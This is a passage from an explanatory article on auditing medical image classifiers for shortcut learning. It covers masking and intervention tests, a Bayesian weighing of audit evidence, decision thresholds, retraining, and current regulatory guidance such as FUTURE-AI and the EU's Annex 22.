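| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to every question about the X-rays. On the 452 questions about findings that were present, "yes" is always correct, and a language model that received no image scored 91.8%. An audit therefore also needs images without the disease.

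RAD-DINO, an image network with a simple classifier on top, followed the label of the new X-ray most closely, yet covering the box hardly affected it. It may have used valid evidence outside the box, or a shortcut. Swapping X-rays can't settle which, because the new patient may also differ in devices, other diseases and how the X-ray was taken. A classifier that relies on chest tubes could therefore pass the test.

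Two radiologists read 100 of the same cases with the box covered, which gives a rare human baseline. One changed 38.4% of the answers that had been correct, and the other changed 13.3%. This suggests that experts can often infer a finding from the rest of the image, so a classifier that does the same isn't necessarily relying on a spurious cue. The boxes partly explain these low rates, because one of the radiologists judged that only 50 of the 100 covered the main location of the finding. On those 50, the two changed 62.2% and 24.4% of their answers. A team that plans a masking test should check the boxes first and, if possible, have an expert read some of the masked images.

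Removing the image is less informative. When the three vision-language models that normally used the X-ray were shown random noise or a photograph of a cat instead, they answered "no" whenever they gave an answer about a finding, so their accuracy depended only on how often "no" was correct.

*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) presents a method that flags predictions in which a model relies unusually heavily on either the image or the text. In a test with a planted hospital tag, it flagged every image shortcut and 73.8% of the text shortcuts, with no false alarms. The test had only 10 to 15 candidate inputs per group, and its shortcut cases were limited to those in which the model had demonstrably followed the shortcut. Because there were only ten clean inputs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 26%.

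### Performance with and without the artifact

If an intervention shows that an artifact affects predictions, the team needs to know how this would affect patients. To find out, it should calculate sensitivity (the share of diseased patients that the classifier detects) and specificity separately for images with and without the artifact.

Suppose a classifier detects 95% of melanomas photographed with a ruler and 70% of those without one. At a hospital that puts rulers beside 60% of its melanomas, overall sensitivity is $0.6 \times 95\% + 0.4 \times 70\% = 85\%$. A clinic that never uses rulers should expect a sensitivity of about 70%. Lesions photographed with a ruler may also be easier to diagnose, so the team should compare the 25-point gap with the effect of adding and removing rulers in the same photographs.

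Some groups may contain no images. The skin-image archive that Nauta and colleagues examined had no melanomas with coloured patches, so testing how the network would classify one required edited images. The best site for external validation is one where the artifact has a different relation to the disease than in the training data.

### How far each result should change the team's mind

A saliency audit and an intervention test both make mistakes, and Bayes' rule shows how much each result should count. It is easiest to apply to odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

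$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{shortcut})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{no shortcut})}$$

The numbers in this example are invented. Before the audit, the team thinks there is a 30% chance that the classifier relies on a shortcut. The saliency audit flags 50% of classifiers that rely on a shortcut and 40% of those that don't. The intervention test is positive for 90% of classifiers that rely on a shortcut and 5% of those that don't.

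| Evidence so far | Probability of a shortcut |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Saliency audit raises no alarm | 26% |
| Saliency audit raises an alarm | 35% |
| Alarm, then a negative intervention test | 5% |
| Alarm, then a positive intervention test | 91% |

An alarm multiplies the odds that a classifier is unsound by only 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, because sound classifiers trigger it nearly as often as unsound ones. A positive intervention test multiplies those odds by 0.9/0.05 = 18.

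Running the intervention test only after the saliency audit raises an alarm would be a mistake. Of 1,000 such classifiers, 300 would have a shortcut, and the audit would miss 150 of them. Testing all 1,000 would find 270 of the 300, compared with 135 if only the 430 flagged classifiers were tested. It would also increase the intervention test's false alarms from 14 to 35.

However, an intervention test needs a specific artifact to test, and suggesting one may be the most useful thing a saliency audit does. The 90% figure assumes that the team tests the right artifact. If the team picks the right one only 70% of the time, the chance of a shortcut after an alarm and a negative test is 17% instead of 5%. The calculation also assumes that the two methods' errors are independent, which may not be true for a shortcut that is hard both to see and to edit.

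### The cost of being wrong

How certain the team has to be depends on what each mistake would cost. Let $C_u$ be the cost of using a classifier that relies on a shortcut and $C_r$ the cost of rejecting a sound one. Rejecting is better when the probability of a shortcut exceeds

$$p^* = \frac{C_r}{C_r + C_u}$$

If a dermatologist examines every patient anyway, using a bad classifier and rejecting a good one might be equally harmful, and the threshold is 50%. If the classifier sends patients home without an examination, using a bad one might do 19 times as much harm as rejecting a good one, and the threshold falls to 5%. In the invented example, the probability is still 5.3% after a negative intervention test, so the team would need more evidence before using the classifier this way.

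The saliency audit alone would change the team's decision only if the threshold lay between 26% and 35%. The intervention test could affect the decision at almost any threshold, because its results are far apart.

### Use, restrict, retrain or reject

A team can use the classifier if the suspected features have little effect on its predictions, its performance holds up in every group and at an outside site, and the remaining risk is below the threshold. The approval should cover only the kinds of patients and equipment included in the audit.

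Restricting the classifier means not using it on images with the artifact, or asking staff to stop producing such images. This works only if the classifier performs well enough without the artifact. The network that Nauta and colleagues studied did badly on benign lesions without a patch, so excluding images with patches would have left a poor classifier.

Retraining can reduce reliance on a known shortcut. One simple approach is to show the network more of the rare combinations, such as melanomas without rulers. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, combined this with a method that divides the network's internal representation of an image into two parts, $z_1$ for the disease and $z_2$ for the shortcut. Training minimises

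$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \lambda\, D(z_1, z_2)$$

where $D$ measures how strongly the two parts depend on each other and $\lambda$ sets how much that matters. On handwritten digits, chest X-rays and retinal scans, the best results came from combining the two approaches, which worked better than rebalancing alone. The method needs a label for the shortcut in every training image, so it can't help with one that nobody has named.

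*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* also found that rebalancing has limits. In its experiment with the view of the X-ray, only adding the artificial X-rays kept reliance on the shortcut near its unbiased level at every strength of bias. Duplicating the rare combinations of view and disease didn't, and neither did ordinary cropping, rotation and recolouring.

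A retrained classifier needs a new audit, with fresh images for the intervention tests. A hospital may have no right to retrain a commercial product. If the supplier can't fix the problem and the classifier doesn't work well enough without the shortcut, the remaining option is to reject it.

### What current guidance asks for

*FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025, BMJ) is the broadest guideline. In it, 117 experts from 50 countries agreed on 30 recommendations for medical AI, each with less than 5% disagreement. For tools in clinical use, it "highly recommends" testing on external data, testing again at each local site, and auditing periodically, for instance once or twice a year.

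The guideline is less demanding about explanations. It highly recommends that developers ask users at the design stage whether they need explanations at all. Evaluating the explanations is only "recommended", even for tools in clinical use. Developers who do so should first measure whether the explanations are correct, then study their effect on users, including whether they cause overconfidence. One suggested check is that explanations don't point to shortcuts, but the guideline gives no method or pass mark for this. A classifier that uses a shortcut can also pass the check if its map is unfaithful and doesn't point to the shortcut.

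Lekadir and colleagues leave open who should carry out the audits and who is accountable for errors. They also note that retraining faces a legal obstacle, because under current rules changing a product after its release would invalidate the manufacturer's original validation. They want future regulations to allow local changes within limits agreed in advance.

Four scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026) proposed a more specific procedure for heatmaps in *Evaluating Explainability*, which represents their own views and not the agency's policy. They would first check that a map stays stable under small changes to the image, then that it matches expert annotations, then that it is faithful to the model, and finally that it helps doctors. They set no pass marks and expect developers to justify their own for each use.

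Their order saves doctors' time, but it is better suited to choosing maps to show doctors than to auditing a classifier for shortcuts. Lago and colleagues give the example of a classifier that uses patient information in the background of an image. A faithful map of this classifier would match the annotations badly, so a strict filter would discard the map that revealed the fault. An audit should therefore check faithfulness before overlap.

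The draft Annex 22 to the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice names explanation methods directly, but it covers AI in the production of medicines, not in diagnosis. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) reports that the 2025 draft asks for SHAP or LIME explanations, demonstrably independent test data and confidence thresholds. The draft drew about 1,300 comments, and in February 2026 the European Medicines Agency expected to publish the final version by the end of the year (EMA, 2026). GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the agency also scheduled a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026 to gather expert advice, partly because it was reconsidering the draft's exclusion of generative AI from critical uses.
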